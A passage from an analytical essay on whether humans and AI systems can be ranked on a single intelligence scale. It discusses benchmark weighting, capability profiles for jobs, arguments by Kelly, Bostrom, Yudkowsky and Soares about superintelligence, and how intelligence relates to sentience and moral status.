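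Across seven benchmarks of the first type and eleven of the second, Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse a benchmark was, the more sensitive its ranking was to such changes. This is a pattern in existing benchmarks, not a law, but it has a simple explanation. If every task ranks the models in the same order, such changes can't alter the overall ranking, and one task would have been enough. A benchmark that covers many abilities includes tasks that rank the models differently, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each task.

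The Intelligence Index contains a decision of this kind. AA-Briefcase compares models' work and gives each model an Elo rating, the measure used for chess players. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a lead of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 points to the index, where only 4 points separate first place from third. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have made the same lead worth 3 points, as long as no score reached the maximum.

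The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4 is so large that comparing them requires no rescaling. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for comparisons across years and keeps the weighted Intelligence Index for current models. It estimates the Progress Index with item response theory, the family of methods that Ho and colleagues' model resembles.

### Matching profiles to jobs

A firm may not need an overall ranking if it can compare what a model can do with what a job requires. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. If the most she can clear is two metres, she will fail at three. We can predict much less from knowing that she has cleared 85 per cent of her past jumps, unless we also know how high the bar was.

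Prunty and colleagues chose 18 capabilities in four groups: memory, executive control (such as planning and managing attention), understanding objects and space, and social communication. For each capability they wrote a scale of demands from 0 to 5, where most adults could meet a demand at level 1 and only a small minority could meet one at level 5. A language model used these scales to label the questions in existing benchmarks. The researchers then used an AI system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level at which it starts to fail on each capability. They tested the method on simulated agents before profiling six AI systems.

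Separately, they asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability was for their work. Multiplying importance by capability gives a suitability score for a whole job or a single duty. The importance ratings and capability scores can be updated independently, so a firm can profile a new model without surveying its staff again.

The AI systems' performance varied more from one capability to another than from one model family to another. This fits the evidence for a common factor, because models with similar strengths and weaknesses are easier to rank. According to the employees' answers, different activities also relied on much the same core capabilities. If that holds widely, the weight given to each capability will change only a little from job to job, which strengthens the case for a single ranking of models.

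But the study's design favours that result. Prunty and colleagues chose capabilities that matter in most workplaces and left out the specialist skills that distinguish one worker from another. The professional indexes from Artificial Analysis include specialist knowledge, and Terra overtakes Grok on them. Using a language model to label questions for testing language models also looks circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the labelling model only applies rules written by people, and that models agree well with human experts on this kind of labelling. That lessens the worry, though a labelling model could still misjudge how hard a picture is for the same reasons that other models fail on it.

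A more serious limit is that the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the job required. Suppose a job needs at least level 3 in both memory and communication, and its staff rate the two equally important. A system at levels 5 and 2 averages 3.5, so it gets a higher suitability score than one at 3 and 3, even though only the second can do the job. Prunty and colleagues accept that their scores don't show whether a system meets such thresholds. They recommend using the scores to decide which systems to try out, just as employers can use an aptitude test to shortlist applicants who must still pass a probationary period.

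## What rejecting a single scale does and does not imply

A firm can match AI models to its jobs without asking which model is more intelligent. But the lack of a single scale does not imply that no machine could ever be smarter than people, although some writers have concluded that it does. A being's place on such a scale would also not be a sound guide to how much it matters morally, though many other people take the scale for granted and use it that way.

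### Kelly's argument

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, Kevin Kelly considers how anyone would rank eight animals, from a squirrel and a parrot to an octopus and a blue whale, by intelligence. He finds no scientific evidence for any such order, only separate measures of different kinds of thinking. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. His argument has two premises:

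1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. One being can be smarter than another only if intelligence has a single dimension.
3. So "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

There is good evidence for the first premise, but the second is false. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives a counterexample from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the blogger at all of these, and so is a better player, however many skills the position requires. This kind of comparison, called dominance, doesn't require deciding how much each skill counts.

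One reader objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but don't have a comparable list for intelligence. That makes it harder to show that one being dominates another, but it doesn't make Kelly's premise true. If a machine beat people at every ability on every proposed list, we could call it smarter without knowing which list was right.

Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which makes sense only if we know what it would mean for a machine to be smarter than us in every way. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. But a general AI system could lose to a specialised chess program and still beat every human at chess. Trade-offs also apply mainly to designs with the same resources. A phone today takes sharper pictures than most digital cameras sold in 2000 and calculates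 faster than the desktop computers of that year, because its makers had better parts. Similarly, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an AI system in a data centre can use far more.

Kelly may be right that no machine will ever do everything better, though he allows that he could be wrong. His claim is a prediction about what engineers can build, and it doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

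### Two thousand skills against one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Kelly that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a composer with a sister who writes better novels. There may be no way to tell which is smarter. But if one sibling is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be silly to insist that the two are equally smart.

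This is because, if all the leads are the same size, the sibling with one strength comes out ahead only if that skill gets more than half of the total weight. If the other skills count equally, that skill must count for more than two thousand times as much as each of them, which few purposes would justify.

The number of skills can mislead, though, because it depends on how we divide them up. A program that translates between any two of 200 languages handles 19,900 pairs. Someone who counted each pair as a skill could conclude that the program was far more intelligent than a person who spoke one language but could cook, argue and raise children. The two thousand skills in the example need to be varied as well as numerous.

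Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply. They argue that to predict the effects of AI, we need to know only that machines will eventually surpass us at skills of immense practical importance, not the exact intelligence level of ChatGPT, people and fruit flies. This gives the comparison a purpose, which partly determines how to weight different abilities. They still have to identify those skills and show that machines will come to excel at them.

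*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* also replies that humans far outdo chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity. This is a good answer to Kelly because it shows that a large lead can exist without a single scale. It is weaker evidence that AI will open up a similar lead over us. The paper also mentions that human intelligence put people on the Moon, but the Apollo programme took around 400,000 workers and centuries of written physics. The gap between the species therefore owes a great deal to cooperation and writing. AI systems may share that advantage. Bostrom (2009) points out in *Superintelligence* that each copy of an artificial mind can start with everything its predecessors learned.

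### Superintelligence as near-dominance

Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence avoid most of the difficulty about weights. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) describes an intellect far ahead of even the cleverest people "in practically every field", including social skills and wisdom as well as science. His 2009 definition requires it to vastly outperform the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

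All three definitions come close to requiring dominance, but the later and the earlier ones allow some exceptions with words such as "virtually" and "significant". Exceptions are necessary because no machine could far surpass humans at every intellectual activity, as I. J. Good required of his ultraintelligent machine. At noughts and crosses, for example, a careful adult can always force a draw.

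Words such as "greatly" and "vastly" matter too, because the size of a lead affects which weightings can reverse a ranking. Suppose a machine leads people by an average of *a* points in every domain but one, and trails by *b* points in that one. On a weighted average, people come out ahead only if the weak domain gets more than a ÷ (a + b) of the total weight.

| Machine's lead elsewhere | Its deficit in one domain | Weight at which people draw level |
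|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 40 points | 50% |
| 20 points | 60 points | 25% |
| 10 points | 90 points | 10% |

A machine with a large lead nearly everywhere would rank above us on almost any weighted average. If its lead is small, one serious weakness can reverse the ranking under ordinary weights. Someone also has to decide which domains are "significant" or "of interest", so the definition still requires a little weighting.

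The definition also excludes some things that are more capable than any person. A company can build an airliner, which nobody can do alone. Bostrom denies that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, partly because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

### Whether people will keep some advantages

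A clear definition doesn't show that such a machine is likely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as brains and AI systems have different architectures. They think AI is much more likely to resemble what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system, which is superhuman at some things and far below human ability at others.

There is good reason to expect a system with a different architecture from the brain's to make different mistakes from people, but not necessarily more of them. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet no human is better at long division.

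An uneven profile also does not guarantee that people will be ahead somewhere. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compare a model with people by counting how many standard deviations it scores above or below the human average on each test. They measure jaggedness by the spread of those scores, and illustrate the method with two tests. By this measure, a model that is ahead of people on every test is still jagged if its lead varies, and has a jaggedness of zero only if its lead is the same on all of them.

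| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model's abilities are still uneven, but it beats the human average on both tests. Two tests are far too few to compare AI with people in general, and Google has since released stronger models. But the example shows that a machine's abilities can be very uneven without any of them falling below ours.

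Schneider's view leads her to warn that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction is not reassuring in itself, because a savant system could do a great deal of harm with the abilities it has.

### One missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. A weighted average doesn't capture this, because strengths can offset any weakness in the average even when they can't in a particular job.

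Suppose a job has five stages that use different abilities, and it fails if any stage fails. A system succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of the first four stages but only 20 per cent of the time at the fifth, so it finishes the job about 19 per cent of the time. Raising its success rate at each of the first four stages to 99.9 per cent would increase that figure only to about 20 per cent, while raising its success rate at the fifth to 90 per cent would increase it to about 86 per cent.

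One Useful Thing's December 2025 newsletter essay *The Shape of AI* gives an example in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The work took two days, and the researchers estimated that it would traditionally have taken about 12 work-years. The system was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1 per cent of errors, but because of them, the researchers couldn't fully automate the process.

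The same essay describes how quickly a bottleneck can disappear. AI systems could summarise a book well before they could make good slides about it, because they were poor at producing images with readable text. When Google improved its image generator, presentations suddenly improved too. The historian Thomas Hughes called a lagging part that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient". A system held back in this way may look further from doing a job than it is.

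Bottlenecks are a strong objection to the claim that AI can replace a person outright, but a weaker one to calling it more capable, because a person can often supply the missing ability. If a researcher sends the emails, the AI can still do most of the 12 years' work in days.

### Intelligence and power

Other obstacles to progress would remain even if AI had no weak abilities. A system might propose ten times as many good drugs, but clinical trials would still need patients, who take time to recruit and monitor. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

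That goes too far, because a better mind can get more out of old data and choose more useful experiments. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915 without any new observations. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, which may be one reason AI has made so much progress there. But Kelly is right that nobody can work out how a drug affects patients over five years just by thinking harder.

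Yudkowsky and Soares concede that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power. A forecast that AI will take control therefore needs both a ranking by intelligence and an account of how the system would get money, equipment or people's cooperation, and how quickly.

### The line and the path

Even if AI ends up ahead of people at nearly everything, a single scale may be a poor description of how it gets there. A 2025 forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, argues that it makes no sense to put people and AI on the same scale, because no human has AI's mix of abilities. When its author asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words, the model wrote 401, though it could write computer code and use dozens of languages.

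One commenter reported that o3, a newer OpenAI model, got the word count in the example right. Another pointed out that people would struggle to improvise a speech of exactly 269 words without counting. But the complaint doesn't depend on that example. The critic still said no when asked whether the line would at least describe the long-term trend if AI came to surpass human abilities broadly.

A defender of the graphs expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If that happened, a single line would work reasonably well. If a machine overtook people at ten abilities, one a month, the ten crossings would look like one on a graph covering a century. If it overtook them at one ability every three years, 27 years would pass between the first crossing and the last, and the date on which the line crossed the human level would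 depend on how the abilities were weighted.

Calculators passed people at arithmetic decades ago, while the best models still occasionally miscount coffee mugs. Even if arithmetic is an early exception, as a defender of a single scale could reasonably argue, the scale doesn't show which abilities machines have and which they lack. Anyone deciding which work to hand over while machines are still overtaking people needs to know that.

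### From intelligence to moral standing

People have often treated intelligence as a measure of worth. A New Atlantis post about Kelly's essay notes that eugenicists a century ago wanted to forcibly sterilise people with low IQ scores. The post adds that a belief in general intelligence doesn't logically lead to such views, but it raises a concern about what would happen to humans if people ranked machines above them and took that ranking to measure worth.

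The philosopher Peter Singer gives the best-known argument against any such step in *All Animals Are Equal* (1986). People differ in intelligence, strength and nearly everything else, so he takes equality to be a rule about how to treat people, not a claim that they have the same abilities. The rule is that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. A clever person's toothache doesn't count for more than a dull person's. Singer then asks why intelligence should entitle humans to exploit other animals if it doesn't entitle one human to exploit another. In the version in *Animal Liberation*, he quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people.

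Equal consideration doesn't mean identical treatment. A pig can't vote, so a right to vote would be no use to it, but it can feel pain. Singer draws the boundary of moral concern at sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it can suffer, whereas kicking a stone along the road does it no harm.

The argument does not depend on intelligence having more than one dimension. A person can accept it while believing in a perfect scale of intelligence, or can reject every such scale and still deny the argument by tying moral standing to one particular ability.

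Many philosophers tie higher moral status to particular abilities. Immanuel Kant held that beings who can govern themselves by reason are ends in themselves, whom nobody may treat merely as a means. Newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack that ability, yet most people believe they have full moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* finds that no existing theory fully explains how they can have it when most animals do not. Some replies in the encyclopedia's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* base moral status on an attribute that more people share, while others extend full status by courtesy to those who lack the required attribute.

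*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that abilities also come in degrees, so a theory has to justify where it draws the line for moral status. John Rawls compared having enough of such an ability to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than one near the edge. On such a view, a superintelligent machine that qualified would have the same standing as a person. Because the view counts only one kind of ability, a nutcracker's memory and Deep Blue's skill at chess would not give them any standing.

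Intelligence can still affect how much a being has at stake. Singer suggests that killing most humans is wrong partly because they have desires and purposes that extend into the future. According to Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, many plausible theories imply that differences in mental abilities affect how well or badly an animal's life can go. But more intelligence doesn't always mean more suffering. A person may dread an operation for weeks, but can also understand that the pain will soon stop, which a dog at the vet can't.

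### How people judge

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) says that people's views of an animal's moral status correlate strongly with its general intelligence. Experiments partly support this. In 2016 the psychologists Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan found that people thought intelligence mattered to the moral standing of unfamiliar animals, including an invented species, but gave it less weight when the animal was a pig. In 2012 Brock Bastian and colleagues found that meat eaters credited a cow or sheep with less of a mind after reading that it would be slaughtered. The correlation may therefore arise both because people care less about animals they consider stupid and because they credit animals they want to eat with less intelligence.

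Shiller expects intelligence to influence attitudes to AI in a similar way. To estimate how many "digital minds" there may be by 2050, he gives a system 1 to 3 points for each of five traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and squares the total. A system with 10 points therefore counts as about twice as "minded" as one with 7. This single scale weights the traits equally. Shiller makes clear that it measures how much a system looks like a candidate for moral concern, so a machine that felt nothing could get the maximum score.

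### Why intelligence and sentience may separate in AI

Jones (2022), in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, distinguishes sentience (pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences) from cognition (which includes learning, memory and language). In animals, the two may often go together because both depend on nervous systems with a shared evolutionary history. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the two might not be correlated in AI, which has no such history.

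How far intelligence and consciousness could separate depends on what consciousness requires. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) describes the main positions. Computational functionalists think that the right computations would produce experience in any material. Ned Block has suggested that something biological may also be necessary, and Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably belongs only to living things. If Block's suggestion is right, a machine that lacks the necessary biology could outperform us at every task without feeling anything. Even if the functionalists are right, high test scores wouldn't prove that a system performs the right computations, and a system that does perform them might do badly on most tests.

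For Singer, a superintelligence without feelings would have no more interests than a stone. Other philosophers think strong desires might be enough to give a system interests even without conscious experience, though Shiller notes that this is still disputed. If they are right, some kinds of intelligence would be more relevant to whether a system has interests, because it needs a certain amount of intelligence to have stable goals.

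### Profiles of consciousness

Consciousness may have several dimensions too. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton propose five:

- the richness of perception, which can differ from one sense to another in the same animal;
- the richness of pleasant and unpleasant experience;
- the unity of experience at one moment, which may be lower in an octopus, whose arms have large nervous systems of their own;
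- the connection of experience across time, including memory of past events and planning;
- awareness of oneself as distinct from the rest of the world.

"Dimensions of Animal Consciousness" concludes that no single scale ranks species as more or less conscious, and that each species has its own profile. This closely resembles the case against a single scale of intelligence, and it raises the same difficulty of deciding how much weight to give each dimension. Singer's argument gives the most weight to pleasant and unpleasant experience. Someone who thinks killing is worse when the victim has plans would also give weight to how connected an animal's experience is over time. An animal could be high on one of these dimensions and low on the other.

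Intelligence decreases gradually down to systems as simple as a thermostat, with no obvious point at which it must begin. By contrast, many philosophers think that a being either has some conscious experience or has none, and that its consciousness profile matters only if it has some. Before anyone can fill in such a profile for an AI system, they need a reason to believe that the system has any experience.

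Meertens and colleagues avoid that problem by evaluating "awareness", meaning a system's ability to take in, store and use information to reach its goals. They want profiles that describe both a single drone and a whole swarm and predict how well each will do its job. But awareness in this sense is very close to the working definition of intelligence. A profile of a firefighting swarm could help a fire service decide whether to use the swarm, but it would not show whether the drones can suffer.
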